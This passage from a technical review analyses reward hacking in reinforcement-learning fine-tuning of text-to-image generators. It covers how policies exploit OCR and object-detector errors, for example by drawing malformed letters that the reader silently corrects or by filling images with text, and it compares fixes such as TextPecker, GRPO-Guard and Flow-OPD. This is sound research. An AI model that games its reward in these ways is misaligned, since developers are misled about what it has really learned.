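An OCR reward can penalise a fault only if the fault changes the text that the OCR model returns. Suppose the A on an "OPEN LATE" sign has lost its crossbar, but the model still returns "OPEN LATE". The edit distance is 0, so the sign gets the maximum score. In *TextPecker*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that OCR scores are unreliable for both training and testing because OCR models correct malformed letters in this way. They trained a recogniser to mark malformed characters and built a new reward on its output.

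### Why readers overlook malformed letters

OCR models are meant to return the right character whatever the font, lighting or blur. Their training data pairs many different shapes with the same label, so they learn to ignore the differences between those shapes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TextVerifier* that checking whether a character is well formed instead requires sensitivity to small departures from the correct shape. In one of their examples, PP-OCRv6, a recent PaddleOCR model, gives a clearly malformed Chinese character a confidence above 0.99. Weighting the reward by confidence, as Sun and colleagues do, would not have caught this error.

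Vision-language models also tend to return likely words. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a model that read "PEAEC" as "peace". *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) found that these models read real words accurately but often fail on meaningless ones. Some models replace a malformed character with the nearest valid one, according to *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (2026).

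The problem is worse in Chinese. Chen and colleagues explain that a wrong letter in English changes the word, so the OCR score falls, but readers usually still recognise a Chinese character with a missing or extra stroke.

This tolerance is useful for reading a smudged receipt, but a text-to-image model can exploit it in training. If the OCR model corrects a malformed letter, the sign scores the same as a clean one, so training reinforces both equally, as it did with Janus-Pro's fused bodies under the detector reward. Once the OCR model returns the right text for every sign, the reward no longer favours better-shaped letters.

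Zhu and colleagues also found that OCR systems often skip badly blurred or distorted text. If a reward penalises surplus text, the image model can therefore avoid the penalty by making that text illegible instead of leaving it out.

### How many malformed characters the readers caught

To measure the problem, Zhu and colleagues built a test set of 1,061 samples, some whole images and others marked regions within an image. People annotated 861 samples from image generators, and a program produced the other 200. Each reader had to transcribe the text and put a marker in place of every malformed character. A result counted as correct if the number of markers was close enough to the true number of malformed characters. For example, 7 to 14 markers were acceptable for ten malformed characters.

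The table gives the F1 score on whole images. F1 combines precision (the share of reported faults that are real) and recall (the share of real faults that the reader reports). A perfect score is 1.

| Reader | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5 | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| GOT-OCR-2.0 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| MonkeyOCR | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.107 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5 | 0.170 | 0.226 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 0.162 | 0.228 |
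| Doubao-Seed-1.6, thinking version | 0.214 | 0.121 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.183 | 0.153 |
| TextPecker, built on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| TextPecker, built on InternVL3-8B | 0.870 | 0.927 |

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first three systems, which are OCR systems, cannot report a malformed character. The general models were instructed to mark characters that were both structurally flawed and "unrecognizable", so a model that recognised a flawed character could reasonably have transcribed it without a marker. TextPecker had learned from labelled examples which faults to mark.

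Chen and colleagues ran a stricter test on Chinese text. Human annotators checked 7,358 characters in 308 generated images and confirmed 642 errors. Flagging every character that PP-OCRv6 read with confidence below 0.90 caught 223 of the errors, or 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 37, while Gemini 3.7 Flash caught 347 but also flagged 1,122 correct characters. Models released in the summer of 2026 therefore still have this weakness.

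On the same images, TextPecker caught 491 errors (76%) but also flagged 531 correct characters, so fewer than half of its flags were right. Its F1 was 0.590, far below the 0.925 in its own test. Chen and colleagues were promoting a competing verifier, which scored 0.844. They counted only errors in a character's form, whereas TextPecker's labels include blur and misalignment, so some of the false alarms may be characters with those flaws.

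### How the recogniser learned to mark faults

Zhu and colleagues generated text-heavy images with models ranging from the old Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Qwen-Image. An OCR model drafted a transcript of each image. Annotators then corrected it, replacing each malformed character with one marker and using a different marker where the letters of a word had merged too badly to count. This gave about 690,000 labelled samples.

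The human labels were enough for English but not for Chinese, which has more than 8,000 characters that can each go wrong in many ways. After training on these labels alone, the InternVL3 version's recall on normal Chinese characters fell from 0.927 to 0.849. Zhu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that makes malformed characters by deleting strokes, swapping them or inserting strokes from other characters. It added about 550,000 samples with faults and 180,000 without. Including these samples in training raised recall on normal characters to 0.962 and F1 for detecting faults from 0.727 to 0.927.

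### A reward for structure and meaning

The reward has two parts. The structure score depends on how many characters the recogniser marks:

$$S_Q = \text{clip}\left(1 - \omega\,\frac{N_a}{N_P},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Here $N_a$ is the number of marked characters, $N_P$ is the number of characters in the image's text, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues set $\omega$ to 5 in training because such errors are rare in the output of good generators but conspicuous. The score therefore reaches 0 once a fifth of the characters are marked as malformed.

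The meaning score pairs each requested word with a word in the image so that the total spelling difference is as small as possible:

$$S_E = 1 - \frac{\sum \text{NED} + U}{\max(|T|, |P|)}$$

NED is the edit distance between two paired words divided by the length of the longer one. $U$ is the number of unpaired words, and $|T|$ and $|P|$ are the numbers of words in the request and in the image. The final reward is the average of the two scores.

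The next table applies the formulas to "OPEN LATE", assuming the recogniser marks the malformed A and the marker counts as one wrong letter in the meaning score.

| Sign | Structure | Meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN LATE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OPEN LATE, malformed A | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| OPEN LANE | 1 | 0.875 | 0.94 |
| OPEN LATE OPEN LATE | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| LATE OPEN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CASH ONLY | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

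The malformed A now lowers the reward by 0.375, and repeating the phrase lowers it by 0.25. But a clean wrong letter lowers the reward far less than a malformed correct one, so a policy that can't draw a good A would gain by drawing a clean N instead. Even a neat "CASH ONLY" gets the same reward as the correct phrase with one malformed letter.

### Results for three generators

Zhu and colleagues trained each of three open generators (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image) once with an OCR reward and once with TextPecker's. They tested the models on GenTextEval, a set of 314 English and 417 Chinese prompts that they assembled mostly from existing benchmarks, and scored the images with the Qwen3-VL version of TextPecker. Each cell gives the scores for the untrained, OCR-trained and TextPecker-trained models, in that order.

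| Generator and language | Structure score | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, English | 0.671 / 0.940 / 0.959 | 0.265 / 0.462 / 0.506 |
| FLUX.1-dev, English | 0.672 / 0.976 / 0.988 | 0.336 / 0.602 / 0.719 |
| Qwen-Image, English | 0.964 / 0.989 / 0.992 | 0.729 / 0.827 / 0.837 |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | 0.933 / 0.953 / 0.973 | 0.810 / 0.874 / 0.897 |

In testing, $\omega$ is 1, so the structure score is 1 minus the share of marked characters. Compared with the OCR reward, the TextPecker reward reduced that share from 2.4% to 1.2% for FLUX.1-dev and from 4.7% to 2.7% for Qwen-Image in Chinese.

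In English, the OCR reward accounts for 93% of the total gain in structure for Stable Diffusion and 96% for FLUX.1-dev. A reward that couldn't detect malformed letters shouldn't have this effect. Many of the untrained models' letters were probably so badly formed that OCR misread them too. TextPecker's labels may also favour such cases, because the definition covers only distortions that impair recognition. In Chinese, where readers correct more faults, the OCR reward achieved only half of the total gain.

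Some of the improvement in the meaning score is unrelated to malformed letters. For FLUX.1-dev, pairing words instead of comparing one long string raised the OCR-trained model's score from 0.602 to 0.644. Replacing OCR with TextPecker's recogniser then raised it to 0.702, and adding the structure score raised it to 0.719.

### How far the gain depends on TextPecker as judge

In these results, the same recogniser supplied the reward and scored the test. If it misses some kind of malformed letter, a policy can produce more letters of that kind and still raise both its reward and its test score. Zhu and colleagues had people label images for the recogniser, but they report no human ratings of the trained generators' images.

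An appendix gives scores for Stable Diffusion, captioned as coming from the InternVL3 version of TextPecker. These would be a partial check, although the InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL versions learned from the same labels. However, the scores for the untrained and fully trained models match, to three decimals, those the main table lists for the Qwen3-VL version, so it is unclear which recogniser produced them.

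The original scoring methods of three older benchmarks provide some outside evidence. They rely on ordinary text-recognition models, so they can confirm better spelling but not better letter shapes. The TextPecker-trained model beat the OCR-trained one in nine of eleven comparisons and was slightly behind in the other two. In one of the nine, Stable Diffusion's word accuracy on CVTG-2K was 0.596 with TextPecker training and 0.513 with OCR training, but TextPecker's own meaning score was lower for the TextPecker-trained model, at 0.593 compared with 0.671. Zhu and colleagues suggest that ordinary recognition models overrate flawed text, but that explanation doesn't fit well here because the two models' structure scores were almost equal, at 0.943 and 0.944.

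Competing teams have since provided stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen-Image on different rewards and measured the share of Chinese characters that their own verifier accepted. The share was 0.812 for the untrained model, 0.822 with a reward based only on recognition and 0.919 with TextPecker's reward. A copy trained with the verifier itself as the reward reached 0.915. TextPecker's gain in Chinese therefore isn't just an effect of its own scoring, though the verifier is also automatic.

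The evidence for English is mixed. Hu and colleagues retrained FLUX.1-dev with each reward and found almost no difference on GenTextEval, where the structure scores were 0.838 with OCR and 0.836 with TextPecker, and the meaning scores were 0.589 and 0.582. They set $\omega$ to 1 instead of 5, which greatly reduces the penalty for malformed letters and may explain the weaker result. But on CVTG-2K, TextPecker's reward gave clearly better word accuracy, 0.772 compared with 0.686 for OCR.

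### Faults that the new reward misses

The recogniser flags malformed characters but doesn't measure how badly malformed they are. Xie, Ye and Chen (2026) point out in *Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* that a character with one wrong component therefore gets no more credit than one that is wrong throughout. They trained Qwen-Image with a reward that gives partial credit for each correct component. Their model reached 0.979 on TextPecker's own structure score for Chinese GenTextEval, compared with the published 0.973 for the TextPecker-trained model. The difference is small, and they did not rerun the TextPecker training.

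TextPecker's matching for Chinese treats characters independently and ignores their order. A jumbled Chinese sentence can therefore score as well as a correct one, just as "LATE OPEN" scores as well as "OPEN LATE" in English.

Decorative lettering creates the opposite problem, because the recogniser may penalise letters that a designer would accept. On images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, TextPecker's F1 for detecting faults was 0.752 under normal conditions but 0.571 with extremely stylised text. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate changes to letter shapes are hard to tell from errors. With $\omega$ at 5, a few false alarms can reduce the structure score to zero, so training probably favours plain fonts, as the OCR reward seemed to do.

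*TextAlign* (2026) uses a general vision-language model to judge letter shapes, but that approach might not avoid these errors, because such models did poorly in both tests of fault detection.

The reward also scores only the text in the picture. Zhu and colleagues write that training on text rewards alone inevitably makes images less attractive and lowers their quality. They added PickScore and the Aesthetic Score to the reward in further runs, but the tables for those runs list only text scores. In Chen and colleagues' Qwen-Image experiment, training on TextPecker's reward lowered ImageReward from 0.665 to 0.629 and a measure of diversity from 0.202 to 0.165.

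## GRPO-Guard and Flow-OPD: changing the training update and leaving the reward as it is

TextPecker changes what the reward measures, while GRPO-Guard and Flow-OPD keep the reward and change how training uses it to update the model. GRPO-Guard repairs the limit on the size of each update. Flow-OPD trains a separate model on each reward and then combines these models into one. Both papers report better images at similar GenEval and OCR scores, but the detector and the text reader still make the same mistakes.

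### Why clipping fails on favoured images

GRPO clips the ratio $r$ of a step's probability under the updated network to its probability under the network that generated the image. It applies an upper bound of $1+\epsilon$ when the image has a positive advantage and a lower bound of $1-\epsilon$ when the advantage is negative. Clipping restrains both kinds of update equally only if the ratios stay balanced around 1, and *GRPO-Guard* reports that they do not in flow models.

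Let $\Delta$ be the distance that an update moves the centre of a step's bell curve, $s$ the width of the curve and $z$ the random draw. For a single number in the image, the ratio is then

$$\log r = \frac{\Delta z}{s} - \frac{\Delta^2}{2s^2}$$

The first term averages to zero, but the second is always negative, so the typical ratio falls below 1. The second term is larger in magnitude when the curve is narrow, as in the late steps, where the sampler adds little noise.

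The average log-ratio is negative for any two different probability distributions, so language models have the negative term too, although *GRPO-Guard* presents it as a difference from them. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the full ratio still averages exactly 1, because a few large ratios balance the many that fall slightly below 1. But Flow-GRPO code usually averages the log-probability over all the numbers that make up the image instead of summing it. The random terms then largely cancel, while the negative terms don't, so nearly all the ratios can end up below 1. On a small test model, the formula predicted an average log-ratio of −0.0027 at the last step, which matched the measured value.

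To see how this affects clipping, suppose the image consists of 65,536 numbers and an update moves the centre of each curve by 0.001. Each curve's width is 0.20 at an early step and 0.05 at a late one. The clip ranges are the ones *GRPO-Guard* used, 0.0001 for Flow-GRPO and 0.000002 for its own method.

| | Early step | Late step |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio | −0.0000125 | −0.0002 |
| Standard deviation of the log-ratio | 0.00002 | 0.00008 |
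| Flow-GRPO: ratios above the upper bound | almost none | almost none |
| Flow-GRPO: ratios below the lower bound | almost none | 90% |
| GRPO-Guard: ratios above the upper bound | 30% | 30% |
| GRPO-Guard: ratios below the lower bound | 30% | 30% |

At the late step, Flow-GRPO's clipping stops 90% of the updates that make disfavoured images less likely and almost none of those that make favoured images more likely. At the early step, it stops none of either kind. *GRPO-Guard* measured the same pattern in Flow-GRPO, where many ratios fell below the lower bound, but only at the final step, and none exceeded the upper bound at any step.

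If favoured images contain large lettering or a bare background, training can therefore move towards those features without limit. *GRPO-Guard* identifies this lack of a limit as the root cause of the hacking seen in Flow-GRPO.

### Ratio normalisation and gradient reweighting

GRPO-Guard replaces the ratio with a normalised one:

$$\log \hat r = s\left(\log r + \frac{\Delta^2}{2s^2}\right) = \Delta z$$

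Adding the second term cancels the negative shift. Multiplying by $s$ removes the effect of the curve's width, so the same clip range can work at every step. In the example, the update moves the centres equally far at both steps, so the normalised ratios have the same spread and clipping affects the same share of them.

The steps also differ in how strongly they change the network. At the start of an update, Flow-GRPO's gradient is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{dt}/\sigma$, where $dt$ is the length of the step and $\sigma$ its noise level. With steps of equal length, the late step in the example would have four times the gradient of the early one. *GRPO-Guard* measured differences of about 20 times in practice. After normalisation, the gradient is proportional to $dt$ alone, so the method divides by $dt$ in the final objective:

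$$J = \frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{dt}\,\min\left(\hat r_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\hat r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\right)$$

Here $G$ is the number of images in the group, $T$ is the number of steps and $A_i$ is the advantage of image $i$. This reduced the differences between steps to a factor of about 2.5, so a few late steps no longer dominate training.

In an ablation on the OCR task, correcting the average ratio alone considerably slowed the loss of image quality. Equalising the spread helped further but slightly slowed the rise in OCR accuracy, because clipping stopped more of the favoured updates. A reweighting scheme from another method, TempFlow-GRPO, made the OCR score rise much faster, but quality fell much earlier.

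*λ-Controlled GRPO* criticises ratio normalisation for correcting symptoms. This criticism seems too strong for the shift in the average, because the term GRPO-Guard adds is exactly the shift the formula predicts. The two methods differ more in how they handle the spread and how much weight they give each step. *λ-Controlled GRPO* reduces the weight of steps whose predicted shift exceeds a budget and reports better text accuracy than the strongest earlier stabiliser it tested.

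These formulas use no information about the picture beyond its advantage. For example, the sample script for *GRPO-Guard* in VeRL-Omni's documentation reuses the Flow-GRPO set-up for training Qwen-Image on OCR and changes only the loss, the clip range and the experiment name.

### Proxy and gold scores

*GRPO-Guard* tests its method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and on FLUX.1-dev with DanceGRPO, a similar training method that keeps the noise level constant. Each model was trained on GenEval and OCR rewards in separate runs, with no KL penalty, and Stable Diffusion was also trained on PickScore.

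The gold score combines image ratings from three learned models, HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. The paper divides each rating by the original model's rating and averages the three results, so the original model's gold score is 1.00. Each cell below gives the score without GRPO-Guard and then with it, after the same number of training steps.

| Model and training method | Task | Proxy score | Gold score |
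|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | OCR | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.88 / 0.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.88 / 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | OCR | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 1.02 |

The proxy scores are nearly equal in every row, so the higher gold scores don't simply come from less successful training. On three of the four rows, GRPO-Guard restored the gold score to about the original model's level. On the fourth, the GenEval run on Stable Diffusion, it recovered less than a third of the loss. ImageReward in that run was 1.06 for the original model, 0.85 after ordinary training and 0.87 with GRPO-Guard. Liu and colleagues' KL penalty did better on the same model and task. ImageReward rose in their run, though they used different prompts.

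GRPO-Guard also used a lower learning rate, 0.0001 on Stable Diffusion and 0.0002 on FLUX, compared with 0.0003 for the baselines. The rates differ because GRPO-Guard's gradients have a different scale, so they aren't directly comparable, but some of the benefit could come from smaller updates.

Human evaluators compared images from GRPO-Guard with images from the baseline methods, using 100 pairs for each of the GenEval and OCR tasks. The paper reports that they clearly preferred GRPO-Guard on image quality and overall quality. These comparisons don't show whether people liked GRPO-Guard's images as much as the original model's.

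### What the gold score cannot certify

The project page for *GRPO-Guard* describes the gold score as "human-perceived quality", but all three of its components are learned models. None of them counts objects or compares the text in an image with the requested text letter by letter, so an attractive image with the wrong count can still have a high gold score. The paper also computes the gold score on the PickScore prompts, so the score may miss damage that appears mainly on prompts like the GenEval or OCR training prompts.

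The gold score can be wrong even as a measure of quality. In the PickScore run, ordinary Flow-GRPO raised it to 1.16, but the images *GRPO-Guard* shows from that run have nearly identical faces across different starting noise and bodies with distorted proportions. PickScore is a learned preference model like the gold score's components, so it may share some of their weaknesses. The averages also shouldn't be read as percentages of quality, because ImageReward has no natural zero point, so the size of a proportional change depends on where its scale starts.

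The paper's scores on tasks the model was *not* trained on are more informative about counts and spelling. Ordinary training on OCR lowered Stable Diffusion's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.52, whereas training with GRPO-Guard raised it to 0.65. Ordinary training on GenEval barely changed OCR accuracy, from 0.58 to 0.59, whereas GRPO-Guard raised it to 0.71. The OCR reward didn't use the detector, so training on OCR gave the policy no direct incentive to exploit the detector's errors. GRPO-Guard therefore seems to preserve skills that the reward doesn't measure. These scores don't measure how many passing images are wrong on the task used for training.

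### Text that spreads across the image

In sample images from the OCR run on Stable Diffusion, the lettering takes up more and more of the picture from about the middle of training. Eventually the images contain almost nothing but text, with the requested scene gone and little variety between them. With GRPO-Guard, the spelling improves while the samples stay at about the original model's quality.

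The edit-distance reward doesn't measure the scene or the size of the letters, but that alone doesn't explain why the text grows. One explanation is that PaddleOCR misreads lettering that people can read. *GDRO* gives an example in which the text looks correct to a human but is so slanted that the OCR reward is only 0.50. If large, straight lettering avoids such errors, it gets a higher average reward even when the spelling is no better.

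A user study in *GDRO* supports this explanation. People chose the best image from the original FLUX.1-dev, a model trained with the paper's own method, and two versions of a Flow-GRPO model, with OCR scores of 0.87 and 0.95. For text accuracy, they called 83% of the comparisons a tie among the trained models and chose the two Flow-GRPO versions in 4% and 6% of cases. For image quality, they chose the 0.95 version in 8% of cases, the 0.87 version in 18%, and the original model in 33%. As the OCR score rose from 0.87 to 0.95, people thus saw little improvement in the text and found the images less appealing.

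UnifiedReward's score for how well the images fit their prompts followed a similar pattern, rising from 3.26 for the original model to 3.29 at an OCR score of 0.87, then falling to 3.12 at 0.95. *GDRO* argues for a competing method, but its comparison of the two Flow-GRPO versions doesn't depend on that method. Different groups have now observed the growth in lettering on both Stable Diffusion and FLUX.

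### When a small score gap becomes a large update

GRPO-Guard limits updates after GRPO has computed the advantages. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking to an earlier step, the division by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, they show that

$$\|\nabla J\| \propto \frac{1}{\sigma_r}$$

for given differences from the group's average, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. This is the source of the "illusory advantage" that they find with learned preference models. If such a model has a slight bias towards dark images, for example, training can amplify the bias until every image is dark. This happened in their run with UnifiedReward. They add that clipping can dampen such updates but can't stop training from pursuing unreliable gains in score.

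Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in the group, and an image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. But win rates don't remove the amplification. If the model ranks eight images without ties, the best one gets an advantage of about +1.5 whether the differences are large or barely visible. The method helps only if the model's comparisons of close pairs are more reliable than a scoring model's ratings of single images. Wang and colleagues argue that they usually are.

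Their experiments used HPSv2, CLIP and UnifiedReward as the ordinary rewards, not a detector or an edit distance, and the argument applies only partly to scores computed by rule. Suppose 24 signs should show the same 20-letter phrase, and PaddleOCR reads 23 correctly and finds one wrong letter in the last. That sign scores 0.95 and gets an advantage of −4.8, the same as if it were unreadable. Dividing by the group's standard deviation has magnified the gap, but a wrong letter isn't a trivial difference unless PaddleOCR misread the sign.

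Win rates computed from the same OCR scores would still give the sign an advantage of −4.8, because in a group with only two different scores, the advantages depend only on how many images have each score. Giving the sign a different advantage would require a different judge.

The GenEval reward can magnify small differences between images before GRPO's division does. On counting prompts, the confidence threshold excludes a giraffe detected at 0.89 but includes one at 0.91, so two almost identical pictures can differ by 0.25 in reward. GRPO's division then turns that gap into a full-sized advantage.

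Pref-GRPO's argument applies more directly when a rule uses continuous values. Sun and colleagues' OCR reward includes PaddleOCR's confidence, so two perfectly spelt signs might score 1.90 and 1.91. If all the scores in a group are that close, training will push the model towards tiny increases in confidence.

### Flow-OPD and the fixed mix of rewards

A developer usually wants one model that can count, spell and produce attractive pictures, but training on one reward doesn't guarantee this. The model that *Flow-GRPO* trained on PickScore, for example, scores 0.51 on GenEval, compared with 0.63 for the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. *Flow-OPD* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines models trained separately on different rewards, instead of combining the rewards.

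They use Flow-GRPO's published GenEval, OCR and PickScore models as teachers. The new model, the student, starts from a merger of the teachers' weights. It then generates images from the training prompts, and at each step the teacher for that type of prompt predicts the velocity it would have used. Training minimises

$$w(t)\,\|v_{\text{student}} - v_{\text{teacher}}\|^2$$

where $w(t)$ is a weight that depends on the step. The student thus gets a specific target at every step, whereas GRPO applies one score to the whole path. A further term pulls all images, whatever their task, towards a fourth teacher trained on DeQA and PickScore. It resembles a KL penalty, but the reference is a model trained for attractive images instead of the original one.

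The main comparison is with a model trained by GRPO on GenEval, OCR and PickScore. Each training epoch used the prompts and reward of a single task, and the epochs were divided among the three tasks in a fixed 3:1:1 ratio.

| Model | GenEval | OCR | DeQA | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 0.59 | 4.07 | 21.64 |
| GenEval teacher | 0.94 | 0.65 | 4.01 | 21.53 |
| OCR teacher | 0.64 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 21.69 |
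| PickScore teacher | 0.51 | 0.69 | 4.22 | 23.19 |
| Fixed mix | 0.73 | 0.83 | 4.33 | 21.84 |
| Fixed mix, starting from merged teachers | 0.84 | 0.86 | 4.18 | 21.87 |
| Flow-OPD, starting from merged teachers | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4.31 | 23.05 |

Flow-OPD scores close to the best teacher on each task, and its 0.01 lead over the OCR teacher is too small to mean much. It scores far above the first mixed model, but that model is a questionable baseline because its GenEval and OCR scores are identical to those Fang and colleagues list elsewhere for a mix that also includes DeQA. Before they added DeQA, the mix had reached 0.82 on GenEval and 0.86 on OCR. The mixed model that started from merged teachers is a fairer comparison, and Flow-OPD leads it by 0.09 on GenEval and 0.07 on OCR.

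DeQA and PickScore served as rewards for some of the teachers, so their scores aren't independent evidence of quality. On ImageReward, which no teacher was trained on, Flow-OPD scored 1.36, compared with 1.23 for the fixed mix and 1.02 for the original model. Without the term for the fourth teacher, Flow-OPD scored 1.26.

There is some evidence that the skills also transfer to T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark for complex prompts. The original model scored 0.593 on counting, and the model merged from the teachers scored 0.646. Distillation raised the merged model's score to 0.684, while mixed-reward GRPO lowered it to 0.627. This suggests that targets from separate teachers preserve counting better than alternating rewards do, though all the scores come from automatic judges.

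### Slower exploitation of the same errors

GRPO-Guard's clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch. Because that version changes throughout training, clipping limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can eventually get from the original model. A KL penalty compares the policy with the original model, so it also discourages moving far away. The two can work together. In the supplement to *GRPO-Guard*, when both methods were trained on the OCR task with a KL penalty of weight 0.04, GRPO-Guard had a higher gold score than Flow-GRPO.

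The supplement also claims that GRPO-Guard identifies and cuts off "potentially harmful updates", but the method can detect only that an update is large. If PaddleOCR reads a sign with a malformed letter as correct, GRPO-Guard treats it like a clean sign, and over enough rounds the policy can still learn to draw the malformed letter. Slowing the damage still helps, because the policy can learn more of the real skill before the images deteriorate, and a developer who checks them has more time to stop training.

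Flow-OPD doesn't use the detector or the text reader while training the student, so the student can't find new errors in them to exploit. But it can inherit the exploits its teachers learned. If the OCR teacher draws malformed letters, the student is trained to draw them too. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the student learns the mistakes of teachers that fail to produce correct images. Their GenEval and OCR teachers are also favourable cases, because both have DeQA scores close to the original model's. A teacher that produced flat drawings would pass those on as well, except where the fourth teacher counteracted it.

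*GRPO-Guard* lists reward hacking caused by flaws in the reward model as a limitation, and proposes a larger reward model whose scores are closer to the gold score. A larger model would slow training considerably, because GRPO scores many images for each update. For a rule-based reward, a larger detector or text reader would address only the cases where it misreads the image.

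## Training prompts written with the benchmark's own script

Liu and colleagues kept GenEval's 553 test prompts out of the training set, so their model's score of 0.95 is a held-out result in the sense that the model hadn't trained on those prompts. But they generated the training prompts with GenEval's own script and used GenEval's detector to score images in both training and testing. The score therefore shows that the model can satisfy this detector on new prompts of a familiar kind. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would perform with other objects, other wording or other judges.

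### What deduplication removes

A large batch of training prompts generated with GenEval's script will include some of the test prompts. Liu and colleagues removed these, and treated prompts that differ only in object order as identical. If "a photo of a book and a laptop" is in the test, "a photo of a laptop and a book" can't appear in training.

This rule, as stated, misses some pairs of prompts that describe the same scene, such as "a photo of a dog left of a bench" and its reversed version, "a photo of a bench right of a dog". With 80 object classes and four directions, the script can generate 25,280 position prompts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniGen2*, reused 50,000 of Flow-GRPO's training prompts for their image generator, and by Flow-GRPO's task ratio about 20,600 of these would be position prompts. If the script drew them at random and nobody removed the reversed versions,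 more than half of the 100 position prompts in the test would have a reversed version in training.

Even fewer distinct counting prompts are available for training, at most 160, because the script can write only 240 and 80 of those are in the test. By the same ratio, about 14,700 of the 50,000 prompts would be counting prompts, so each of the 160 would appear about 90 times. For roughly nine in ten of the test's counting prompts, training would include the same object with a different number, such as two or three giraffes when the test prompt is for four.

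In reinforcement learning, the policy carries over experience with the checker from training to the test, rather than memorised answers in the ordinary sense, because training doesn't show it a correct image for any prompt. If the detector counts a certain smear as a giraffe, the policy can discover this on prompts for two and three giraffes and then use it on the prompt for four. Removing "a photo of four giraffes" from the training set doesn't prevent this, because the templates, object classes, colours, directions and checker all stay the same.

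### How other projects separate their prompts

*UniRL-Zero* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed Flow-GRPO's practice, training on 50,000 random GenEval prompts that didn't overlap with the test prompts. Its model's GenEval score rose from 0.69 to 0.80, and to 0.85 when a language model first reasoned about the prompt and expanded it. But training on prompts in the benchmark's format doesn't guarantee a high score. Without that reasoning, the position score rose only from 0.32 to 0.35, whereas Flow-GRPO raised its model's position score from 0.24 to 0.99.

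A training set can also cover a wider range than the test. In *ReasonGen-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) expanded the script's vocabulary from 80 objects to 308 and added a template for prompts with two kinds of object, each with its own count. This gave 12,552 different prompts, or 12,367 after they removed those that overlapped with the GenEval test. During training, they used the vision-language model Qwen-2.5-VL instead of GenEval's detector to judge whether each image matched its prompt.

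This training set also included prompts modelled on or taken from two other benchmarks. After training on it, Janus-Pro-7B's GenEval score rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but its counting score rose only from 0.59 to 0.62. The counting gain may have been small partly because the policy never trained against the detector used to test it. But the training lasted just 300 steps and used a different generator from Flow-GRPO's, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the judge. Training with a separate judge can also lower the GenEval score. When Zhang and colleagues used a smaller version of Qwen-2.5-VL as the judge, the score fell from 0.57 before reinforcement learning to 0.45 after it.

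*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used the strictest check of these projects, but only for GenEval 2. It reduced each prompt to its objects, numbers, attributes and relations, and excluded training prompts that matched a test prompt on all of these. The comparison treats "A left of B" and "B right of A" as the same relation. For the original GenEval, the paper reports only that no training prompt matched the wording of a test prompt, either exactly or after normalisation. A training prompt that said "B right of A" where the test said "A left of B" would pass that check.

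### Four degrees of separation

A test can differ from training in its prompts, the objects or numbers in them, the prompt style, or the judge. Each change rules out a different explanation for a high score.

| New in the test | What training and test may still share | Explanation that a high score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Templates, objects, numbers, colours, relations and checker | The policy learned responses to particular prompts |
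| Objects or numbers | Templates and checker | The policy learned habits that work only for those objects or numbers |
| Style of prompt | Checker, or a similar detector | The policy can respond only to GenEval's templates |
| Judge | Prompts and templates | The gain exists only in the training checker's verdicts |

The judge and the prompts can be changed independently. A new judge can score images made from GenEval's own prompts, and GenEval's checker can score images made from paraphrased prompts. In Flow-GRPO's main result, only the prompts change.

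### New objects and larger numbers

To see how a model handles new objects, Liu and colleagues trained one on 60 of the object classes and tested it on the other 20. The last column gives their main model's gain on the standard GenEval test.

| Task | Unseen objects, before | Unseen objects, after | Gain | Gain on standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
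| Two object | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Colors | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Position | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Attribute binding | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Overall | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The gain on unseen objects is about four fifths of the gain on the standard test. This is good evidence that the policy did not just learn a separate trick for each object. Position and counting lost the most, so some of what the policy learned seems tied to particular objects.

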